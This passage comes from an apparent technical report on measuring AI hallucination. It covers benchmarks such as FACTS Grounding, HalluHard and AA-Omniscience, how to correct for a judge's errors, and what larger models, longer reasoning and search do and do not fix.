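Among later tests, VeriScore leaves out opinions and advice, which no search can confirm, and HalluHard checks claims in conversations of several turns, as well as the sources the model cites. Some recent tests no longer average over claims. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a set of 120 legal tasks, a document gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A brief with 99 true claims and one invented precedent would score 99 per cent under FActScore but zero under this rule, which is closer to how the judge in *Mata* treated the lawyers.

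It helps to know what the judge is given before relying on any such test. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis gives the rubric judge the submitted work but not the sources it cites, and instructs the judge to assess citations on whether they are present, specific and well formed. A specific, well-formed citation would therefore pass even if the paper did not support the claim or did not exist. This is a reasonable simplification in a test of whether the work got done, but the scores cannot support a vendor's claim about accurate citations.

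### Answers from a supplied document

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, from December 2024, tests how well models answer from a supplied document of up to about 20,000 words. It has 1,719 examples, of which Google keeps about half private. Three models from different developers judge the answers, and the benchmark averages their verdicts because a model tends to favour its own output. The judges first reject answers that do not address the request, since a vague reply can be faithful to the document but useless. They then check whether the document supports the remaining answers.

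A year after releasing FACTS Grounding, Google made it one of four parts of the FACTS Benchmark Suite, alongside closed-book, search and image questions. No model averaged above 70 per cent at launch. The average is little use for diagnosis because a gain in closed-book knowledge can offset a loss in faithfulness to sources. Someone checking whether a model misreads its sources needs the separate grounding score.

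Vectara, a company that sells search-based AI systems, has run a narrower leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise supplied articles, and a small classifier estimates how many of the summaries contain something the article does not support. On the original short articles, the best models eventually made such errors in fewer than 1 per cent of summaries. In November 2025 Vectara switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, many of them much longer, and several leading reasoning models had error rates above 10 per cent. The low rates on the old test were accurate for short articles but were little guide to error rates on long reports. The leaderboard also lists how often each model answers and how long its summaries are, so readers can spot a model that avoids errors by copying out one sentence.

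The weak point of such a leaderboard is the classifier. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with FaithJudge, a language model that is given other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. These examples show where models tend to go wrong with that text, and FaithJudge's verdicts match human ones more closely than the classifier's do. However, people must label summaries for every new article, so the test is harder to renew.

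GDP.pdf, a benchmark by Surge AI, uses long professional documents and grades answers against a checklist. The version that Artificial Analysis runs has 100 tasks, which draw on 4,592 pages and have 1,275 criteria in total. The judge is given one criterion and the answer, but not the document, so it can detect a missing or incorrect figure that the checklist asks for but may miss a false statement that the checklist doesn't cover.

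The main score counts only attempts that meet every criterion, and the best model in October 2026 scored 33 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model can score this low even if it meets most criteria, because a task has almost 13 of them on average. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 13 only about a third of the time.

All of these tests score answers against the document, whether or not the document is true. A model would get full marks for repeating a document's claim that the Olympic Games took place on Mars. To find errors that come from false sources, the tester needs documents with known mistakes and a second answer key that gives the correct facts.

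### Asking several times

A model that answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly could be making random slips or failing the same three questions every time. Telling these apart requires several attempts at each question. If the slips are independent, the model gets a question right four times in a row 89 per cent of the time and sixteen times in a row 61 per cent of the time, and it gets nearly every question right at least once. If it always fails the same three questions, all three proportions are 97 per cent.

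*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a benchmark built on this idea. Its 544 easy prompts are grouped into families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a photo that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

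The researchers tested 18 models. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts right on a single attempt. On the question families, all five scored 100 per cent when one success was enough, but averaged 85.8 per cent when every attempt had to be right. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score under the stricter rule, 92.4 per cent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including faster and cheaper ones, scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent when one success was enough, but as low as 18.6 per cent when every attempt had to be right.

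So these models could nearly always do the task, and their failures were mostly slips. The every-attempt score is the better guide for a process that runs unattended, because a user who asks once doesn't benefit if another attempt would have worked. The one-success score is better for judging whether a remedy such as repeated sampling could help. On factual questions, lucky guesses can inflate this score, as they can in the re-elicitation test.

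The researchers deliberately looked for weak spots. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would strike people as absurd. The best model's score of 92.4 per cent therefore does not mean that it is unreliable on 8 per cent of all easy questions. Visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, so the score is fairly weak evidence about a text-only assistant. A firm can use the method more easily than the result, by asking each of its own questions several times in several wordings and reporting both scores.

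### Questions from real users

Benchmark questions may have little in common with what people ask, so developers can test on samples of their own traffic. For its GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, turned web search on, and had a grading model with web access check the claims in the answers.

In one test, 4.5 per cent of the claims made by the reasoning version of GPT-5 were false, compared with 12.7 per cent for the older o3, a reduction of 65 per cent. The share of answers with at least one major false claim fell from 22.0 to 4.8 per cent, a reduction of 78 per cent. A reader who sees only "78 per cent fewer" cannot tell whether the figure counts claims or answers, or whether it includes minor errors.

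Such a test covers the questions that matter most to the developer's users, but outsiders cannot repeat it because the prompts are private and their mix changes as people learn what the product is good at. Search was also on, so the drop in errors could come from either the model's knowledge or its use of web pages.

A firm with its own assistant can run a better-controlled test by drawing a random sample of past questions, removing personal details, and giving the same fixed set to the old and new systems. Sampling only from complaints could miss convincing false answers, because users complain about errors they notice.

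### Wrong keys, leaked questions and easy questions

Benchmarks contain errors too. If 3 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97 per cent. A model that scores higher has matched some of the wrong keys, which suggests that they were in its training data.

Selecting for hard questions raises the share that have a wrong answer key. Suppose a tester drafts 10,000 questions, 200 of which have a wrong key, and keeps only those where a fairly good model's answer doesn't match the key. If the model answers 80 per cent of the sound questions correctly, 1,960 of them remain. Nearly all of the 200 faulty questions also remain, because a correct answer doesn't match their key. The share of wrong keys rises from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. Before publishing the benchmark, the tester should therefore have someone check the questions that every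 strong model fails.

Wrong keys matter most for models that make few errors. If 2 per cent of keys were wrong, about one of the 50 answers Argon gives would be correct but marked wrong, and it has only two wrong answers in total in the table. Fable would gain one or two spurious errors on top of about ten real ones. Small tests are also vulnerable. When Artificial Analysis released its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), it corrected two answer keys in a long-document reading test with only 25 questions. It also updated the judge and warned that old and new scores on that test are not directly comparable.

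*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers have entered a model's training data. It raises the score without changing the error rate in use, because the test then measures memory of those particular questions instead of general knowledge. The usual defence is to keep the questions private. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published with the original version and released a new public sample, while keeping the other questions private.

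It then compared net scores on public and private questions for 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. The scores matched this closely partly because the company had adjusted the public sample to behave like the private set. The match is useful as a baseline for future models. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is the likely reason.

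A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models get almost everything right, so it no longer separates them. AA-Omniscience was quickly approaching saturation. In November 2025 the highest accuracy was 39 per cent and only three models had a net score above zero. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-5.5 at 57 per cent accuracy on its leaderboard for the same questions. The October 2026 revision of the benchmark dropped the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and cut the total to 3,000.

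The company calculates that net scores fell by an average of 2 points as a result, with a median fall of 0.6. A firm that tested its assistant on the old version in September and the new one in November could mistake the change of questions for a decline in the assistant. Changes of this size cannot explain the overall trend, because Fable scored its 79 per cent on the harder set. To measure its own progress, the firm should test both systems on the same version of the benchmark, or keep some questions the same in every version.

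### Correcting for the judge's errors

Nearly all of these tests use a model as the judge, and the judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some false claims, and it flags some true ones. Let *s* be the share of false claims it catches and *f* the share of true claims it wrongly flags. If the true error rate is *e*, the measured rate *m* is

*m* = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

and therefore

*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

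If a judge catches 90 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones, a measured error rate of 30 per cent corresponds to a true rate of (30 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 29 per cent, so the correction hardly matters. But a measured rate of 6 per cent corresponds to a true rate of only about 1 per cent.

At the lower rate, about 12 of every 1,000 claims are false and 988 are true. The judge catches 11 of the 12 and wrongly flags 49 of the 988, so more than four fifths of its 60 flags are mistakes. A remedy that lowered the measured rate from 30 to 6 per cent would seem to have removed 80 per cent of the errors, but it would really have removed about 96 per cent. Even a system that made no errors would have a measured rate of 5 per cent, and its developers could spend months trying to fix errors that do not exist.

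The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *f*. When the true error rate is low, a one-point uncertainty in the judge's false-flag rate can be as large as the error rate itself. If the judge wrongly flags 4 per cent of true claims instead of 5, the measured 30 per cent still corrects to about 30, but the measured 6 per cent corrects to 2.3 instead of 1.2. If the judge wrongly flags 6 per cent, the measured 6 per cent corrects to zero.

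To estimate the two rates, people should check a random sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The true claims in the sample give *f*. When errors are rare, the sample will contain too few false claims to estimate *s*, so the tester may have to collect known errors from earlier systems or alter names and dates in true claims. Altered claims can be easier to spot than natural errors, which would make the estimate of *s* too high. OpenAI reported that its grader for the GPT-5 test agreed with people on 75 per cent of claims, but a single agreement figure is not enough because the formula uses the two rates separately. A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's.

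The rates at which a judge wrongly flags true claims and catches false ones can also differ between the systems under test. Suppose two assistants each have a measured error rate of 6 per cent. The judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the first assistant's true claims, but only 2 per cent of the second's, because the second keeps closer to the wording of its sources. If the judge catches 90 per cent of the false claims from both, the true error rate is 1.2 per cent for the first assistant and 4.5 per cent for the second, almost four times as high.

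## Measuring what larger models and longer reasoning leave

Developers often make a model larger and let it reason for longer in the same release, so a fall in errors between two releases does not show which change caused it. To separate the two, a tester can ask several sizes of model from the same family the same questions, with reasoning off and on. Using one family matters because models from different developers also differ in their training text and in how readily they decline to answer. The tester marks every reply as right, wrong or no answer, then splits the results by how common each fact is.

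*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this procedure to Qwen3, a family of open models with reasoning that users can switch off in the prompt. The questions are closed-book and come from TriviaQA. The table gives results per 100 questions and model sizes in billions of parameters (weights).

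| Parameters | Wrong without reasoning | Corrected by reasoning | Made wrong by reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 68.4 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 43.6 |
| 14 | 40.9 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| 32 | 38.8 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 34.9 |

With reasoning on, going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters removed 25 errors, but a further fourfold increase removed only 9. At the largest size, turning reasoning on changed the result on about one question in six. It corrected 10 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, a net reduction of 4 errors. In those 6 cases, the written reasoning often contained remarks such as "Hmm, not sure".

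Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model that gets a question right half the time will often get it right in one run and wrong in another. Running the no-reasoning setting twice shows how many answers change even when the setting stays the same.

The table also doesn't show why the largest model still gets 35 questions wrong. It may never have stored those facts, or may have stored them but failed to recall them.

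### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Calderon and colleagues built a test to tell these two failures apart. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they give the model the page's text up to the answer. The passage about Love and Money, a Scottish band, names three of its founders and stops at "along with bassist", so a model that has stored the fact should continue with Bobby Paterson. A second task gives much the same passage and ends with a question. The model answers each task eight times, and the fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right. Reasoning is turned off because the model could otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

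The recall test takes the passage away. Two *direct* questions follow the order of the original text (who was the bassist who formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again?), and two *reverse* questions swap the order (which band did Bobby Paterson form with them?). To pass, the model must get more than half of its answers right on all four questions. The researchers ran this test with reasoning off and on, and gave each fact one of five profiles:

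- *Encoding failure*: the model has not stored the fact and cannot answer the questions in either mode.
- *Recall failure*: it has stored the fact but cannot answer in either mode.
- *Direct recall*: it has stored the fact and answers without reasoning.
- *Recall with thinking*: it has stored the fact but answers only with reasoning.
- *Inference without encoding*: it fails the storage test but answers with reasoning, perhaps by working the fact out or guessing well.

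The 13 models were the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5, three GPT-5 models, two GPT-4.1 models and four sizes of the open model Gemma 3. Together they gave about 4.5 million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
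| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning, and still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent with it. Most of the facts they still got wrong were therefore already stored in their weights. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20 per cent of those they had not stored.

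The 34 per cent is higher than the error rate a user would see, because a fact fails the recall test if the model misses just one of its four questions. The 11 to 12 per cent is slightly too low for a system that always reasons, because it leaves out facts that the model recalls directly but fails to recall when it reasons, as sometimes happened with Qwen3.

The researchers conclude that scaling improves storage more than recall, and cite Gemma 3, where recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent of facts as the model grew. But the larger models also had far more stored facts that they could fail to recall. The share of stored facts that a model could recall in at least one mode rose from about 10 per cent at the smallest size to 33, 49 and then 59 per cent, so size helped with both storage and recall, at least in this family.

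### Rare facts and reversed questions

In the strongest models, a fact's popularity had little effect on storage but a large effect on recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Of the stored facts, it directly recalled 85 per cent of the popular ones but only 63 per cent of the rare ones. A model's training data may have included the names of Love and Money's founders only a few times, always in much the same sentence, whereas it mentioned Oasis in thousands of different contexts. Reasoning added 20 points to recall of rare facts and 11 to recall of popular ones.

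Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on the direction of the question. Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, and a model may answer correctly when asked where the band first played but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Earlier researchers named this the *reversal curse* and often took it to mean that models learn a link in one direction only. GPT-5 passed the direct questions on 83 per cent of the facts it had stored and the reverse questions on 74 per cent. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could often recognise an answer they had failed to produce.

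Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with the re-elicitation test, in which a change of wording or settings corrected most errors, because a model can have the same average error rate under two wordings and still get different questions wrong. A tester who compares only the averages would miss the errors that rewording can correct.

### How far the storage result carries

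The researchers took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages so that even small models had a chance of storing them. They kept only facts with a single clear answer in both directions. Even the facts from the least visited fifth of pages came from Wikipedia, so the 95 to 98 per cent figure is weak evidence about facts such as a supplier's part numbers, a small town's by-laws or a footnote in a specialist journal.

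Correctly completing a passage is good evidence, but not proof, that a model has stored the missing fact. A hundred words about an Italian film narrow down the festivals where it could have opened, so a model might guess the right one. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and few people would guess "Bobby Paterson". Failing the test is weaker evidence that the fact isn't stored, because the model might produce it in another context.

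Recognising the answer in a list is even weaker evidence. One multiple-choice question, about which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, includes "Friends Again" among its four options. A model can rule that out from the question alone, and may have learned enough about the other two wrong options to rule them out too. So the multiple-choice results show that the models have some relevant knowledge, but not that they have stored each fact in both directions.

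Older work explained errors on rare facts differently. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on rare facts rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in model size, and many readers took this to mean that smaller models lacked room to store those facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the same pattern in 93 open models, the largest about 12,000 times the size of the smallest. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy on questions from seven levels of obscurity.

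At the most obscure level, which includes questions about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, the best models answered 22 to 28 per cent correctly. These scores are low partly because the level consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, had failed. Li also dropped about 15 per cent of candidate questions because a smaller model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not, which makes the link between model size and accuracy look more consistent than it is.

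Li measured only recall, so the missed facts could still be stored in the weights. But reasoning helped most at the middle levels of obscurity and did not help at the highest. If models had stored the most obscure facts and struggled to recall them, reasoning should have recovered some, as it did for rare Wikipedia facts. Many of them are probably missing from the weights. Running the passage test on the same questions would settle whether they are.

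Three other results from Li affect how to set up a comparison:

- Open models of a given size showed no clear gain in factual recall between September 2023 and June 2026, although models of the same size became much better at reasoning. A firm that replaces an old model with a newer one of equal size should not expect it to know more.
- Claude Opus fell from 73.5 per cent in version 4.6 to 61.9 per cent in version 4.8, apparently because it declined to answer more often. A tester who counted only right answers would mistake this caution for lost knowledge.
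- Page popularity is a crude measure of how common a fact is. For well-known subjects, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time and the right founding or opening year only 47 per cent. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few say when it opened.

### How many facts a model can hold

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on experiments with hundreds of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. An earlier estimate was 2 bits. Picking one founding year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits, so even at the lower estimate a model with a trillion parameters could hold more than 200 billion such years. But it must also store the names that go with the years, along with grammar, skills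 and everything else.

However, storage capacity may not be the main constraint. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter applies when a model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, and it drops to 1 bit when the model sees each fact 100 times. A rare fact may appear only once or twice, so adding parameters without adding text about such facts could leave many of them unlearned.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that the earlier estimates are too low because researchers stopped training too soon. They trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could learn them all. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each word. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied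 the number of facts the model could learn by the same factor.

The experiment does not mean that a slightly larger commercial model could hold many times more facts. The table that stores a list of numbers for every name grew with the number of facts, and the researchers counted it separately from the rest of the model. Random facts cannot be compressed, so the whole model's storage must still grow at least in proportion to their number. Also, no developer shows a model an obscure birthday 40,000 times.

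### How reasoning recovers facts and invents them

A question such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" has no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help a model answer it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identified two reasons. One is that every extra word gives the model another round of computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning. Beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more filler made the results worse.

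The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. The model named the wrong king without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the answer, it again answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length did not help.

The list helps only if it is correct. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in up to 100 reasoning attempts per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41 per cent of attempts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26 per cent of those with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the answers. Among attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but consistent. Keeping only the attempts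 with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, though a system that can check every step by web search could look up the answer instead.

Switching reasoning on and making it longer are different changes. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) lengthened the reasoning of 14 models and found little or no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, wrong answers from GPT-5 mini rose by more than 15 per 100 questions as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 per 100, and 95 per cent of the new ones were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details and ended "fairly sure" of the same wrong year.

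Where longer reasoning reduced wrong answers, it was again mostly because models more often declined to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly when it reasoned for longer, it declined to answer 93 per cent and answered 7 per cent correctly.

Reasoning can also add errors to longer answers by adding claims. *HalluHard* (2026) found that error rates fell steadily from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, but that more reasoning effort did not consistently lower them. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims and references. If an answer grows from 20 claims with 5 per cent false to 40 claims with 4 per cent false, the error rate falls, but the average number of false claims rises from 1 to 1.6.

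These results do not establish that reasoning models are less reliable overall. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models make up more about things that do not exist than other models do, but such comparisons usually involve models that also differ in other ways. GPT-OSS-20B made fewer such errors at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked at 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a method improved reasoning but made a model less factual.

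Some easy gains may also remain. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by about one point on two closed-book tests. This addition did not help on mathematics, where the models probably already reason well.

### Wrong answers about known facts

A model can recall each fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a detail that rules one out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who could be Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, then say that he did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because it links him so strongly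 with relativity.

The researchers also asked two separate questions about the deciding detail, one for each candidate. The table shows the number of wrong choices and how many of them came from models that had answered both questions correctly. For DeepSeek, the two settings are its ordinary and reasoning versions.

| Model | Errors, low reasoning | Both facts known | Errors, high reasoning | Both facts known |
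|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,089 | 600 | 309 | 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 699 | 424 | 182 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 344 | 198 | 300 | 159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 57 | 92 | 74 |

More reasoning removed 84 per cent of Claude's errors on known facts, but only 58 per cent of its other errors. This is consistent with reasoning mainly helping a model check the candidates against what it already knows. GPT-5.2 gained much less, and Gemini did slightly worse. Gemini's low totals are hard to compare with the others because it helped write the questions.

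The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61 per cent of questions, yet every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest, so splitting the results by fame would not have revealed these errors. Giving the models both scientists' profiles removed all errors in six of the eight settings, even though the models could often state the deciding facts without help.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) finds that as models improve, errors from missing knowledge become rare, while many errors on facts the model knows persist in its reasoning. These errors may therefore make up a growing share of those that remain.

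### What scale cannot reach

Zhao and colleagues give a formal reason why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Suppose the answer is arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday, so that nothing in the question helps to work it out. Let *A* be the true answer, *W* the model's weights and *Y* its reply, and let *I* measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Because the model produces its reply from the weights alone, with no outside source,

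*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *W*).

However long the model reasons, its reply cannot contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. But a quick answer may not use all of that information, so reasoning can still recover facts that the model has stored.

Adding parameters does not help either if the fact is absent from the training text. A model whose training text ends in June cannot reliably name the winner of an election that November, whatever its size. It also cannot reliably state a price from a private contract or the content of a conversation that nobody wrote down. Retraining on newer text can add the election result, but this changes the data, not the scale, and the model will be out of date again after the next election. Where the training text consistently repeats a falsehood, a larger model may learn the falsehood more reliably.

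For other facts, the error curve shows whether scaling still reduces errors. Suppose four sizes of a model, from smallest to largest, make 30, 12, 5 and 5 errors per 100 questions about when universities opened. The last increase in size removed no errors, and five remain. If the passage test shows that the largest model has stored all five correct years, better recall might fix these errors. If it has stored none of them, the developer should look for text that contains them.

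To show that scaling had eliminated errors on a class of facts, a tester would need to define the class in advance and draw new questions from all of it, including its rarest members. The largest model would then have to answer every question correctly on every run, with each fact asked in both directions, and never decline. Even then, zero errors on 300 randomly chosen facts would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model fails on fewer than about 1 per cent of the class.

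Capital cities may be close to this point. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to fewer than 1 per cent of questions about capitals, but to 37 to 47 per cent of questions about founding and opening years. Later models may have narrowed the gap, as the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has roughly doubled since November 2025.

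## Measuring what retrieval leaves

Retrieval can supply facts missing from the training text, which increasing scale cannot do. In the re-evaluation by Kim and colleagues, only the methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected more than a few confabulations. But retrieval also adds several steps between the question and the answer, and each can introduce errors. The final answer rarely shows which step failed, so a tester needs a log of what the system did at each one.

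### One question, seven steps

Suppose a patient in Cardiff asks an assistant what an NHS prescription costs. It is free, because Wales abolished the charge in 2007. Many adults in England still pay a fixed sum per item, so plenty of web pages give a price.

| Step | Error it can add | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model gives the English price from memory | No search |
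| Writing the query | The query is "NHS prescription charge", with no mention of Wales | The wording of the query |
| Ranking | The Welsh page comes fourteenth, and the system passes on only the first five | The ranked list and the cut-off |
| Reading | One page covers both countries, and the model picks the English price | The right answer in the text the model received |
| Resolving conflicts | A 2006 page gives a Welsh price, a newer page gives none, and the model follows the older one | Both pages, with their dates |
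| Writing | The model adds that prescriptions are free throughout the UK | A sentence that no page supports |
| Citing | The answer is right, but the link leads to the English price list | The page behind each link |

The log has to keep the text that the model received, not just the web addresses. *HalluHard* points out that the search service behind SAFE, the automatic fact-checker, returns only snippets of each page, and that models often cannot open the PDF files they find. A list of addresses would show that the system had found a research paper even if the model had read only two lines of it.

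A missing search is easy to see in a log but hard to prevent, because the model has to detect that it may lack the answer. In a side experiment, *HalluHard* tested models on obscure artworks and papers, and on invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about invented items and to guess about real but obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained a few traces of the real ones. A model that decides when to search may therefore skip the search for real but obscure items.

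### The same questions with search off and on

*HalluHard*, released in February 2026, tests the effect of search by running the same opening questions with and without it and reading the sources that the models cite. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up after each answer, until the conversation has three turns. Outside coding, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

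For law, research and medicine, the judge is a pipeline built around GPT-5-mini. It extracts claims that come with a citation, searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs, and compares each claim with up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but the benchmark's questions have answers that do not change over time.

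Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and a single one fails the whole response. To limit the cost, the researchers ran 100 opening questions in each of the other three subjects and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. They ran all 200 coding questions, which gave 600 responses.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the judge on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on 93.5 per cent of verdicts about whether the source existed and 92.5 per cent of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0 per cent of verdicts about existence and 87.9 per cent of verdicts about support, compared with 94.0 and 81.8 per cent for SAFE. About one in eight of the judge's verdicts on support therefore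 differed from the students' consensus, which matters little when a rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent but a lot when it moves by 2 or 3 points.

The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for the two models that the researchers tested both ways.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
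| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by 29 per cent for GPT. The average combines shares of claims in three rows with a share of whole responses in the fourth, so the separate rows are more useful. In two of them, search made the figure worse.

Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm. With 600 responses per setting, a gap of about 5 points could easily arise by chance, and the rate rose by only 3.3 points for Opus on coding and 2.1 points for GPT on legal cases. Most of Opus's rise came from the programming language Elixir, where its rate went from 23.3 to 32.0 per cent, while in R it stayed at 30.0. Still, search plainly did not bring Opus on coding or GPT on legal cases the large improvement it brought both models on medical guidelines.

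### Real sources that do not support the claim

On research questions, search cut Opus's reference failures from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent of claims and its content-grounding failures from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. The two overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper usually fails both checks. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite real sources that do not support them.

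| Per 100 claims on research questions | Opus | Opus with search | GPT | GPT with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly identified | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Real source, claim not supported | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Real source, claim supported | 16.0 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 47.4 |

GPT made almost as many claims of the middle kind with search as without it. Search replaced many bad references with good ones, so more claims reached the second check. GPT became somewhat better at describing real sources, but 49 per cent of these claims still failed, down from 66 per cent without search. For Opus, the share fell from 74 to 24 per cent.

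The difference between the two models may come more from the sources they used than from how well they read them. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open. A firm that sees this pattern in its own logs should try giving the model the full text before paying for a better one.

Errors increased in longer conversations in the three subjects that require citations. Models repeated between 4 and 20 per cent of the wrong references from their first answers in later turns, and GPT-5.2 in its non-reasoning mode repeated 34 of 166. The models were using their own earlier answers as sources. A test that asks each question only once would miss these repeated errors.

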